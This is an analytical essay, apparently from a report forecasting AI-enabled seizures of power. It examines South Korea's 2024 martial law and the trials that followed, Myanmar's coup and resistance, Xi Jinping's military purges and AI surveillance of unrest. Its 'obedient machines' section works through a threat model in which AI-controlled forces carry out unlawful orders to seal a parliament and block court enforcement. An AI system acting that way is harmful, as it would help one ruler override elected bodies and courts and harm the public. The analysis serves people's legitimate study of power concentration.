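Lower in the chain of command, many soldiers were slow on purpose. Some of those heading for an election commission building drove slowly or stopped at rest areas, and a lawmaker's report describes others eating noodles in a convenience store after they arrived. One party leader recalled that some police officers at the Assembly did not seem to know what to do. This behavior looks more like coordination failure, though nobody knows how many of them would have obeyed if they had been sure everyone else would.

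Secrecy made the hesitation worse. Most soldiers did not learn their destination until they were on the way, and the special forces had heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious. But secrecy also helped Yoon, because soldiers who might have refused to move against parliament boarded the helicopters not knowing where they were going. A better-informed force would have been faster, but some of its members might have leaked the plan or stayed in barracks.

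Some of this testimony comes from officers who faced prosecution and so had reason to stress their reluctance. The soldiers' restraint may also have been partly Yoon's choice. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the criminal court that sentenced him took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and direct physical force. If Yoon wanted to avoid bloodshed, a forecaster should not attribute all of the restraint to disobedience.

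The citizens outside helped most early on, when they got lawmakers around the police. They and the lawmakers' staff also made it riskier to use force, since any violence would have been on camera. In one livestreamed scuffle, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed, and he walked away.

The split in Yoon's People Power Party mattered less that night than it did in his later impeachment. The party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, who was on the arrest list, opposed martial law, and 18 members of his faction voted to lift it. The other 172 votes came from the opposition, which needed only 151. Impeachment required 200 votes, more than the opposition had, so the split was decisive. A first attempt on 7 December failed because most of Yoon's party stayed away, but a week later 204 lawmakers voted to impeach him.

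### Removal from office and the trials

Impeachment suspended Yoon, but only the Constitutional Court could remove him. Removal needed six votes, and only eight of the court's nine seats were filled (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). After hearing 16 witnesses, all eight judges voted on 4 April 2025 to remove him. Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June.

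On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court convicted him because he sent armed men to stop the Assembly from working, and that it did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself. On this reasoning, a president who weakened parliament without using force would not be guilty of the same crime, so the verdict does less to deter slow consolidation of power.

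The court gave Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, 30 years. Cho, the national police chief, received 12 years, and the head of the Seoul police received 10. A former military intelligence commander received 18 years, and the head of the Assembly's guards received three. The judges acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because the evidence did not show that they knew of and shared the unconstitutional purpose.

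The appeals court has finished hearing Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection case and will rule on 26 January 2027, as Han Su-hyun (2026) reported in *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. The special prosecutor has again asked for the death penalty. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was sentenced to 23 years, which an appeals court cut to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back for a new appeal hearing because prosecutors had to prove strictly that he intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act.

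On 4 December 2026, the appeals court in the drone case cut Yoon's and Kim's sentences from 30 years to 23, and Yeo's from 15 to 10. The Korea Times reports that the judges read the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly than the lower court had, requiring actual harm to the country's military interests.

These sentences should make the next president's subordinates more cautious, because they have seen a police chief go to prison for obeying. The effect may be weaker for people who know little about the plan, because the two acquittals and, to some extent, the Supreme Court's ruling protect officials who did not share its purpose. This gives subordinates a reason not to ask about the purpose. Yoon's party also has not fully turned against him. Verfassungsblog reports that its new leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, refused to cut ties after the life sentence and endorsed Yoon's reasons for declaring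 martial law.

### How close Yoon came

Yoon's defence, if true, would make the night nearly worthless as evidence about friction, because there would have been no attempt to seize power for friction to stop. He told the appeals court that he had neither the means nor a reason to disable the Assembly for long, and he has described martial law as a warning to the public. Both the Constitutional Court and the criminal court rejected this account, chiefly because of his orders to the troops. Those orders included dragging lawmakers out of the chamber, which a warning would not seem to require.

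The attempt was serious, but the criminal court did not consider the plan highly sophisticated. The 190 lawmakers present were 39 more than the minimum, so the vote would have failed if soldiers or police had kept out another 40. The order to clear the chamber came about 12 minutes before the result. The helicopters had waited 43 minutes for permission to fly, and the first approached about 20 minutes after getting it. With permission at 22:48, they could have arrived soon after 23:00, when lawmakers were still climbing the fences. Even reluctant soldiers might have kept enough of them out by standing in the doorways.

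Better planning could therefore have prevented the vote. Yoon could have cleared the flights in advance, put troops in the building before he went on television, or detained the party leaders first. But each step would have meant telling more people, and the dinner in March had shown him that people he told might object. He had already filled important posts with men he considered loyal, and one of them still refused the most important order.

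Preventing the vote would not have given Yoon control of the country. His approval rating had been as low as 17%, all the main parties opposed him, and the largest trade union federation had called a general strike. I can't give a meaningful point estimate, but a forecaster can reasonably treat the vote as a close call and lasting rule by Yoon as much less likely than a blocked vote.

The attempt also fits poorly with Capozza's theory that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk. Yoon talked about martial law for a year and then acted with a poor plan, no crisis and little support. He may have misjudged his chances, or he may have thought he had little to lose because the opposition was pursuing his officials and his wife. Either way, forecasters cannot assume that a president will hold back when everyone else thinks the odds are bad.

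### The same night with obedient machines

Suppose machines had replaced the soldiers and police at the Assembly. They could climb stairs, force doors and carry people out without killing them, and they would obey the president even when his orders broke the law. Everyone else would still be human. No army had such machines in 2024, but the exercise separates the steps that depended on obedience from those that did not.

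| Step | What happened | With obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Secrecy left the soldiers unprepared | Yoon can withhold the orders until the last minute without losing speed |
| Flight permission | Controllers delayed the helicopters by 43 minutes | The delay remains, because the controllers are human |
| Blockade | Lawmakers climbed fences and got around police | Far fewer get in after 23:04 |
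| Order to clear the chamber | Kwak refused | The machines go in, but may have only 12 minutes |
| Vote | All 190 lawmakers present voted to lift martial law | The vote passes only if 151 members get in and stay in |
| Withdrawal | Soldiers began to leave nine minutes after the vote | The machines stay until Yoon recalls them |
| Impeachment | Members of Yoon's party supplied the missing votes | They may still rebel, but the Assembly needs somewhere to meet |
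| Removal and trial | Judges ruled and police enforced the rulings | The judges can still rule, but machines may block enforcement |

Machines that obeyed the order to storm the chamber might still have failed, because Yoon gave it so late that they would have had only minutes to break through the barricades and disrupt the session. The blockade matters more, because machines that sealed the fences from 23:04 could probably have kept 40 more lawmakers out, and then Yoon would not have needed anyone to storm the chamber.

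The helicopter delay shows why partial automation leaves some friction in place. The controllers held up the flights because nobody could explain them, not to defy Yoon, and as far as anyone knows they had no idea what he was planning. An automated approval system that accepted any request from the defence minister would have removed this obstacle, but replacing only the soldiers would not have.

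With machines instead of soldiers, Yoon himself would also have had to decide how much force to use, including against a crowd that would not move. That decision had fallen to Kwak, the commander told to drag lawmakers out, and he chose to use none. If the criminal court was right that Yoon wanted to limit violence, he might have hesitated too. Machines trained to refuse unlawful orders would instead have refused, as Kwak did, wherever they were deployed.

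If the vote had still taken place with machines outside instead of soldiers, it would have had the same legal force. Its practical force came from the people who heard about it. Until 01:02 an officer could tell himself that the president's order might be lawful. Afterwards every officer knew that the Assembly had rejected martial law, and knew that the others knew. In Singh's terms, the lawmakers had made a fact, and the soldiers left within minutes. Machines loyal to Yoon would have ignored the vote, but the news would still have reached people in the ministries, the banks and the rest of the army, many of whom Yoon would have needed by morning.

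Han Dong-hoon's faction of the ruling party would have opposed martial law even if machines had guarded the Assembly, and perhaps more firmly if those machines had carried their colleagues out. But the faction's opposition mattered because the Assembly could meet freely on 14 December and vote on impeachment. If machines had still held the building, the faction could have done little more than make speeches.

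Courts also depend on obedience. When investigators came to Yoon's residence with an arrest warrant on 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers stopped them. The investigators arrested him at their second attempt, on 15 January. A fairly small loyal force had delayed enforcement of the warrant for 12 days, after the president had lost his powers and most of his allies. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon in the case that covered this obstruction (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon in first martial*, 2026). The guards had to consider their careers and possible prison sentences. Machines would not have had those reasons to give way, so the police would have had to disable them or find someone who could switch them off.

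## Myanmar since 2021: mass resistance to a coup that held the capital

South Korea's crisis ended before strikes or long protests could matter. In Myanmar, the army took power on 1 February 2021. Hospital staff then refused to work, and workers in banks, railways and ministries joined them. Nearly six years later, the generals still hold the capital, Naypyidaw, but they do not control large parts of the country.

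### The coup and the strikes

Myanmar's 2008 constitution divided power between the army and elected civilians. Aung San Suu Kyi led the civilian government, and her party easily won the 2020 election, but the army alleged fraud. On the morning the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. The army installed an ally as acting president, and he handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Coordination failure and elite disunity barely slowed this coup, because the head of the army led it and his generals followed.

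Hospital workers were the first to strike. In the opening days, staff at nearly 100 government hospitals stopped work while most civil servants were still working, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work*. Teachers, engineers, railway workers, customs officers and dockers joined them. Bank employees organised through Facebook and closed most private banks from 8 February, hoping to cut off the junta's cash. By late February, public hospitals were empty, government offices were dark and trains had stopped running, according to The Jakarta Post (2021). In May, The Star (2021) reported that schooling had begun to collapse because teachers, pupils and parents were boycotting state schools.

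Nobody knows how many people went on strike. In late February, the UN's rapporteur on Myanmar put the figure at three-quarters of all state employees (Khoo Thwe, 2021, *Public sector strike shakes military junta*). Frontier Myanmar wrote of hundreds of thousands of civil servants, but about two months after the coup Mizzima wrote of only tens of thousands of workers. By July it was difficult to tell how many were still taking part, because the junta had sacked many strikers and a severe COVID-19 outbreak was keeping other people at home (Taipei Times, 2021).

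The number of strikers also understates the number of opponents. Frontier Myanmar interviewed an official in the home affairs ministry who despised the regime and prayed for its fall, but kept going to work and felt ashamed of doing so.

### From strikes to civil war

Security forces responded with gunfire and night arrests. By early April 2021 they had killed about 550 people, some of them strikers. The killings turned a protest movement into an armed one, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). The opposition's parallel government, the National Unity Government (NUG), now has an armed wing, the People's Defence Force, and loose alliances with ethnic armies that have fought the central state for decades.

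The army's position was weakest in 2024, after three of those ethnic armies launched a large joint offensive in October 2023. A BBC investigation cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Myanmar* found that by late 2024 the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory, while rebels and ethnic armies held 42%.

Since then the army has recovered some ground with help from China, which openly backed the generals and pressed the three ethnic armies to return captured territory, according to International IDEA. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also credits heavier conscription. By the end of July 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, three of them through Chinese mediation, according to ISP-Myanmar's *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026). But it had regained only about 9% of the lost land, because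 it had concentrated on towns and supply routes.

Counts of the towns the army has retaken vary with the method. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* lists 17 by mid-May 2026, while *Myanmar outlook* (2026), from the conflict monitor ACLED, gives about 27 by July. ACLED adds that the army has not fully restored its administration there. ISP-Myanmar's *Bilateral Ceasefires* (2026) estimates that 39% of the country's land was outside army control in late May.

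Min Aung Hlaing has tried to make his rule look normal. He held elections that ended in January 2026 and covered 236 of the 330 townships, and in the spring he became president. The fighting continues, with both sides reporting advances. In November the army announced that it had captured an NUG headquarters and ten other bases in the south. The NUG and its allies in the Karen National Union denied this, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported. Two weeks later Kachin fighters took an outpost and cut an army supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026). Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reports that the army has gained little in the west.

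By July 2026, one monitor had counted 100,114 conflict deaths since the coup (The Straits Times, *'Nothing left except death'*, 2026). The UN put the number of displaced people at more than 3.7 million (The Jakarta Post, *Myanmar mourns as post-coup conflict death toll hits 100,000*, 2026). The authorities have arrested more than 32,000 people on political charges and still hold about 15,000, according to the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners (cited in DVB, *62-year-old political prisoner dies from inadequate medical care in Bago Region*, 2026). The association counts 202 deaths in custody since the coup. A second prisoners' group counts 282 in three years, so both totals may be too low.

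### How non-cooperation weakens a ruler

The strikes exploited rulers' dependence on other people, which Forethought fears AI could end. Scholars of civil resistance use the term "pillars of support" for the groups whose help a ruler needs. In an interview with the Belfer Center, Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, traced the idea to Gene Sharp's work on nonviolent action.

Strikes most directly deprive a ruler of labour and revenue. In Myanmar they left the junta short of people to run utilities and collect taxes. Such losses hurt a ruler less if he has income that doesn't depend on clerks, and ACLED finds that Myanmar's army relies increasingly on mining and other extractive industries. A ruler whose machines could do the strikers' work would lose even less.

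Mass resistance also makes repression riskier for a government, because shooting unarmed people can cause outrage that brings larger crowds onto the streets. In July 2024 Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters, and within weeks the prime minister had to flee the country (Chenoweth and Cebul 2026, *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*). The killings in Myanmar did not bring down the government, but they led to a war against it.

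The third effect, defection, often decides the outcome. When Serbs from all over the country converged on Belgrade in 2000, police officers ignored an order to fire. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Large and varied movements are more likely to include people soldiers know. A huge crowd may also persuade each soldier that his colleagues are wavering, which matters if soldiers, like Singh's coup-makers, want to be on the winning side.

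### Why most of Myanmar's soldiers stayed

Some soldiers and police changed sides in Myanmar, but the data are poor. More than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts defected, surrendered or were captured between January and September 2025, according to a group of former soldiers cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council calls the defections massive, but most outside estimates put the army's strength above 100,000, and the 2,000 includes prisoners who did not choose to leave.

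The timing also suggests that the strikes persuaded few soldiers to leave. The general strike began in 2021, but the largest losses of personnel came in 2024, when hundreds or even thousands of troops surrendered in northern Shan State and Rakhine, some under brigadier generals, according to MoeMaKa's *Myanmar’s Political and Military Situation and Strategy* (2026). Those units surrendered because they were losing battles. Many of the departures in 2025 were related to conscription, which brought in young men who had never wanted to serve.

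Chenoweth offers general reasons why security forces now defect less often. Governments have studied cases such as Belgrade. They train their forces to resist appeals from the crowd and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in foreign troops, who have no relatives among the protesters.

Myanmar's army hardly needed foreigners. Its soldiers were used to treating other citizens as enemies after decades of fighting domestic insurgents. Many lived with their families in closed compounds, which meant that deserters left relatives within the army's reach. The army had also survived a mass uprising in 1988, so soldiers who remembered it had good reason to expect the army to win again. This last reason is an inference from the coordination theory and is hard to test because nobody could safely survey the troops in 2021.

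The army has also compensated for its ground losses with airstrikes. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor had recorded 3,163 airstrike events by May 2026. A few loyal pilots can keep bombing after whole infantry units have surrendered, but they cannot run a town. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* predicted that the army would find the countryside much harder to hold than the towns.

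### What the campaign data measure

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built the best-known dataset on popular uprisings. It covers campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime or win territorial independence. The dataset counts a campaign as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success under this strict rule, because the British took more than a year to leave.

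*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. Outcomes are available for the 565 campaigns that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
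| Success, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Under these rules, Myanmar's 2021 strikes and marches are classed as a failure. The armed campaign has not ended, so it would not yet be included in the success rate.

The gap between the two columns does not prove that nonviolence causes success, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless. Chenoweth reports that the gap remains after controls for regime type, repression and military capacity. The political scientist Alexei Anisin objects that the dataset omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and does not account for crowds who threw stones and burned cars. *3.5% rule*, an encyclopedia article, summarises the criticism and mentions later corrections to the data. Chenoweth acknowledges in notes that about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe.

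The recent success rate of about a third is probably too high an estimate of the chance that the public would reverse an AI-enabled seizure. It covers only countries where a mass campaign had already formed, not those where people were too frightened to start one. It also includes any overthrow of the government, whoever takes over. In Madagascar in 2025, for example, protests drove out the president and ended in a military coup. Most of the campaigns also challenged established rulers, who may be easier or harder to remove than a junta in its first week.

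### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth is also the source of the "3.5% rule", which says that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population at a peak event. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes it as a tendency in past cases rather than a law, though activists often quote it as a target. In Bahrain, more than 6% of the population took part at the peak of the 2011–2014 uprising, and the monarchy survived with help from Saudi troops. Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

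The 3.5% rule may also reverse cause and effect, because people join in large numbers when a government already looks likely to fall. In Myanmar, which has around 54 million people, the threshold would be about 1.9 million participants. The rule also suits strikes badly, because a nurse who stays home for six months may harm the junta more than a marcher does but would not be counted in a crowd.

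### Why campaigns succeed less often than before

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s. In 2022 Chenoweth reported that their success rate had fallen to its lowest in more than a century. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, but this figure covers a different set of movements.

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied on marches and neglected strikes. Social media helped them gather crowds quickly without building organisations that could plan or negotiate. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had violent fringes, up from about a third.

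Other possible explanations are that rulers have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and that the United States has become less willing to punish brutality. Chenoweth gave these arguments less weight in 2020, partly because observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls, as they did with Sudan's until 2019. Chenoweth's later work places more emphasis on a standard set of authoritarian methods, cooperation among autocrats and the decline in defections.

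Digital repression is part of that argument. The state can identify and arrest protesters through the networks they use to organise, and AI surveillance could make this easier. Myanmar's bank workers coordinated through Facebook, and the junta cut off mobile internet. But the evidence that digital repression caused the worldwide fall is circumstantial. Young protesters who organised online still brought down Nepal's government in 2025, then used the chat service Discord to choose an interim one.

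These explanations also overlap, since better repression can itself shrink crowds if surveillance frightens people away. The decline of armed campaigns also suggests that protesters' tactics are not the only cause, because overuse of marches cannot explain why guerrillas lose. However, armed campaigns have been losing effectiveness since the 1970s, long before social media, and rebels lost foreign sponsors when the Cold War ended.

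Myanmar does not fit Chenoweth's 2020 account well. For months, people in many professions used the strikes and mass non-cooperation that Chenoweth recommends, and the movement still failed. It turned violent only after the army had killed hundreds of people.

As with coups, the number of attempts matters as well as the success rate. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the decade before. If the success rate had dropped from 50% to 34%, the expected number of successes would still have risen from 30 to about 33.

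### Holding the capital without controlling the country

The resistance in Myanmar failed to reverse the coup, but it helped keep the generals from controlling the country. They could not hold even a stage-managed election in 94 of the 330 townships. Strikers and protesters deserve only part of the credit, because ethnic armies already held territory before 2021 and have made most of the gains since. The popular revolt added a war in the central regions of Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, where ACLED now records more political violence than anywhere else in the country.

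Forecasters of AI-enabled power seizure should judge resistance by whether it reverses the takeover. Min Aung Hlaing's generals took the ministries, the treasury, the courts and the prisons, and kept them. Recording their coup as a failure because rebels hold the hills would mean doing the same for many other coups in countries with insurgencies, which would make the forecast too low.

Resistance that keeps new rulers from controlling the country should lower the forecast of lasting power concentration. Suppose a seizure has a 10% chance of succeeding, and in half of those cases resistance keeps the new rulers from governing much of the country. The forecast of a seizure stays at 10%, but the forecast of lasting concentration falls to 5% or less. The forecast of lasting concentration should specify a date, because the rulers may gain control later. ACLED expects Myanmar's army to keep the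 upper hand in the short term but not to win decisively, in part because so many young people are leaving the country to avoid conscription.

The 50% in this example would be too high for most rich countries. Myanmar's opposition had mountains, borders that weapons could cross, and allies with decades of experience in guerrilla war. An opposition without these would have to rely on strikes and protests to keep those seizing power from gaining control, and strikes and protests could not do that in Myanmar in 2021.

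## China under Xi Jinping: purges, surveillance and a consolidation that succeeded

Myanmar's generals took the capital in a morning and have spent nearly six years trying to control the country. Xi Jinping came to power without a coup. The Chinese Communist Party followed its usual procedures in making him its leader and head of its military commission in November 2012, and he became president the following March. Friction did not stop him from consolidating power after that. He has ended presidential term limits and removed most of the generals who might have opposed him.

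### Two problems every dictator faces

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators have to control the population and share power with allies who could overthrow them. Allies are the greater danger. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders Svolik counted who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups and popular uprisings removed 32.

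Allies can restrain a dictator only by threatening to remove him, and Svolik explains why this threat can fade. The allies can't see everything he does, revolt is dangerous, and nobody wants to revolt alone. The dictator can therefore take a little more power, perhaps by replacing one commander, without provoking a response. Each success makes him harder to remove. If he succeeds often enough, his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, though most dictators fall before then.

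Suppose a ruler takes five such steps, each with a 10% risk that his allies remove him. He survives all five 59% of the time. If each success halves the risk of the next step, he survives 82% of the time, and most of the danger comes from the first two steps.

Svolik thinks that ruling committees and term limits help a ruler's allies resist him, because he alerts all of them at once if he openly breaks a rule. He also thinks that a dictator who needs the army to suppress protests gives his generals leverage.

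China's leaders learned in 1989 that they could not take the army's obedience for granted. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from the Washington think tank CSIS, John Culver recounts that senior commanders resisted intervention for weeks before troops fired on the Tiananmen Square protesters. Rival camps then competed for control of the army, and by mid-1992 six of the seven regional commanders had lost their posts.

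### Term limits and the anti-corruption campaign

China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two. The presidency carries little power, and Xi's party and military posts had no formal term limits. But his predecessor had given up all three after about a decade, and the vote made it obvious that Xi did not intend to.

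By Svolik's reasoning, this was a good moment for Xi's allies to act against him, because they all saw the change at the same time. None did so in public. Xi had already spent five years on an anti-corruption campaign that removed several people who might have led a revolt. A court jailed the former security chief Zhou Yongkang for life in 2015. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists four senior generals who were also removed in Xi's first five years: two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and two serving members.

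Corruption charges are useful for removing rivals because so many officials are guilty. In the CSIS collection, Thomas Christensen writes that everyone near the top of the army has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. Investigators can therefore choose whom to pursue, and an official whose colleague disappears may hope to escape by keeping quiet. Coordination failure, which usually hampers plotters, probably hampered the people who could have restrained Xi.

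### The purge of the high command, 2023 to 2026

The second wave of military purges began around 2023 and reached officers Xi himself had promoted. By February 2026, Lin and colleagues had identified 101 generals and lieutenant generals purged or possibly purged since 2022. The 101 included 41 of the 47 people who had held the rank of full general during that time.

The total may be too high. China had officially confirmed only 36 cases, and the researchers inferred the other 65 from officers' absences from meetings they should have attended. One regional commander, Wang Qiang, went missing and later reappeared.

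The changes at the very top are better documented. Only two of the seven people appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are still on it.

| Member appointed in 2022 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman | Expelled from the party |
| He Weidong, vice-chairman | Purged in 2025 |
| Li Shangfu, later defence minister | Removed in 2023, then given a suspended death sentence |
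| Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff | Expelled from the party |
| Miao Hua, head of political work | Expelled from the party |
| Zhang Shengmin, head of military discipline | Promoted to vice-chairman |

China's top general, Zhang Youxia, was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and observers had long considered him Xi's closest military ally, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). The defence ministry announced on 24 January 2026 that he and Liu were under investigation. Both lost their seats on the state's version of the commission in August (The News International, *China removes top generals from Military Commission*, 2026), and in September the party expelled them for alleged disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026). No officers openly came to their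 defence in the eight months between the announcement and the expulsion.

On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee, the party's main decision-making body between congresses, confirmed the expulsion of 33 people. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) calls this a record. Sixteen were from the military, according to the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026). They included Huang Ming and Wang Haijiang, both former regional commanders, and Zhong Shaojun, who had run the Central Military Commission's general office and had been an aide to Xi since Xi was a provincial leader.

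The purges also included civilians. Loo (2026), in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, names Ma Xingrui and Liu Jianchao among those expelled. Ma had been party chief in Xinjiang, the western region with the country's harshest surveillance.

The Central Committee has shrunk since 2022, when it had 205 full members and 171 alternates. According to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the October meeting. That is 97 fewer people, though some of them will have died or been ill.

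### Strength or distrust

James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, told The Straits Times that removing the protégés of Zhang Youxia and Miao Hua had strengthened Xi's position, and that whoever controls the army controls the party. Culver similarly argues that Xi is building a force that would obey in a repeat of 1989. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, rejects the idea that Xi has concentrated personal power and describes the purges as the party exercising its normal control over the army.

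Other evidence suggests that Xi distrusts his senior officers. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of the 35 full generals and admirals promoted since 2020 appear to have come under investigation. Xi approved these promotions, so either he cannot identify loyal and competent officers in advance or he stops trusting them once they have power. Christensen concludes that Xi lacks faith in his military.

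Taylor Fravel, another contributor to the CSIS collection, thinks the depth of the purge also points to dissatisfaction with the army's performance. Of the purged officers on active duty, 61% had operational careers rather than political ones. But that figure means little without knowing the share of operational officers in the whole leadership. If 61% of senior officers were operational to begin with, a random purge would produce the same result.

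Xi can evidently remove any general he chooses and thinks he needs to remove many of them. Forecasters judging whether elite disunity can still stop him should give more weight to his power to remove generals than to his distrust of them. The distrust would matter more if it led officers who fear being purged to act together, but there is no public evidence of that. However, secrecy makes such evidence hard to find, and outsiders probably wouldn't learn of a failed plot.

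### The cost in military competence

Lin and colleagues examined 52 key military posts in February and found permanent holders in only 11 and acting officers in another 23. By August, Xi had put newly promoted full generals in charge of key commands, but many other senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

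Replacing the rest will take time. Fravel explains that new regional commanders have to come from the grade below, where 56 officers have also been dismissed or gone missing. Officers normally spend three to five years in a grade before promotion.

The purges may already have affected training. In 2024 China launched large exercises around Taiwan three or four days after events that angered it. In 2025 the delay was 19 days for the April exercise and 12 for the December one. The April exercise was also smaller and looked hastily organised. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and none of the six involved several branches of the armed forces. These comparisons rest on very few cases, and Bonny Lin, who led the research, accepts that political reasons could explain the delays around Taiwan. Routine military activity in the region increased in 2025.

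The purges may also deprive Xi of honest advice. Christensen argues that if generals lost their jobs for doubting that the army would be ready on time, their successors will report only good news. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University expects the disruption to be temporary and thinks younger, better-educated officers could make the army stronger by the 2030s. But he too worries that they would be less able to argue with Xi about a war.

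Nearly all this damage is to China's ability to fight a complex war. It does little to loosen Xi's hold on the party, and a general with no following of his own is less dangerous to him. A ruler who is already in office and at peace can tolerate for years the kind of incompetence that would ruin a coup within hours.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

Xi's second problem is the population. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. The study uses 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China between 2014 and 2020. It combines these with data on nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI.

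They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy the technology. They compared each prefecture, a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings, with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest.

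A booming local economy might cause both unrest and spending. To rule this out, the researchers isolated the unrest predicted by local weather, such as thunder or heavy rain, on days when unrest was happening elsewhere in China. The effect on purchases was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This change in hiring is direct evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's need for officers on the street, although it may increase the need for skilled staff.

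Testing whether the technology works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Their main estimate is roughly:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

A is the amount of AI that police had bought by the previous quarter, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with average AI purchases (A = 0) and 0.69 in one with purchases one standard deviation higher (A = 1), a reduction of 25%. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

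The researchers checked whether the result arose simply because well-run local governments buy more technology and also have less unrest. Neither a history of unrest nor AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, clearly reduced the effect of the weather on unrest, which makes the result more convincing.

The study also found that companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became more likely to start exporting. Chinese police thus helped pay for the development of better surveillance tools, which other governments could buy.

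### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate of a one-quarter cut is imprecise. With all the controls included, the standard errors are consistent with a cut of anywhere from about 2% to about 54%. Weather alone also did not strongly predict unrest, so the estimate depends on combining weather with unrest elsewhere in China. It could therefore be wrong if prefectures with more police AI were less sensitive to national waves of unrest for some other reason that the checks missed.

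Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, and most were probably too small to endanger the national government. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few troubled places could strongly influence the results. Censorship could hide other events, although the effect was similar for more and less politically sensitive types of unrest. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

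The political scientist Minxin Pei disputes the importance of technology more directly in *The Sentinel State* (2024). He argues that Chinese surveillance works mainly because the party has a vast organisation of police and informants, which technology supplements. His argument is consistent with a one-quarter cut, since cameras and software would still have helped. But it implies that a government with the same technology and no such organisation might gain much less.

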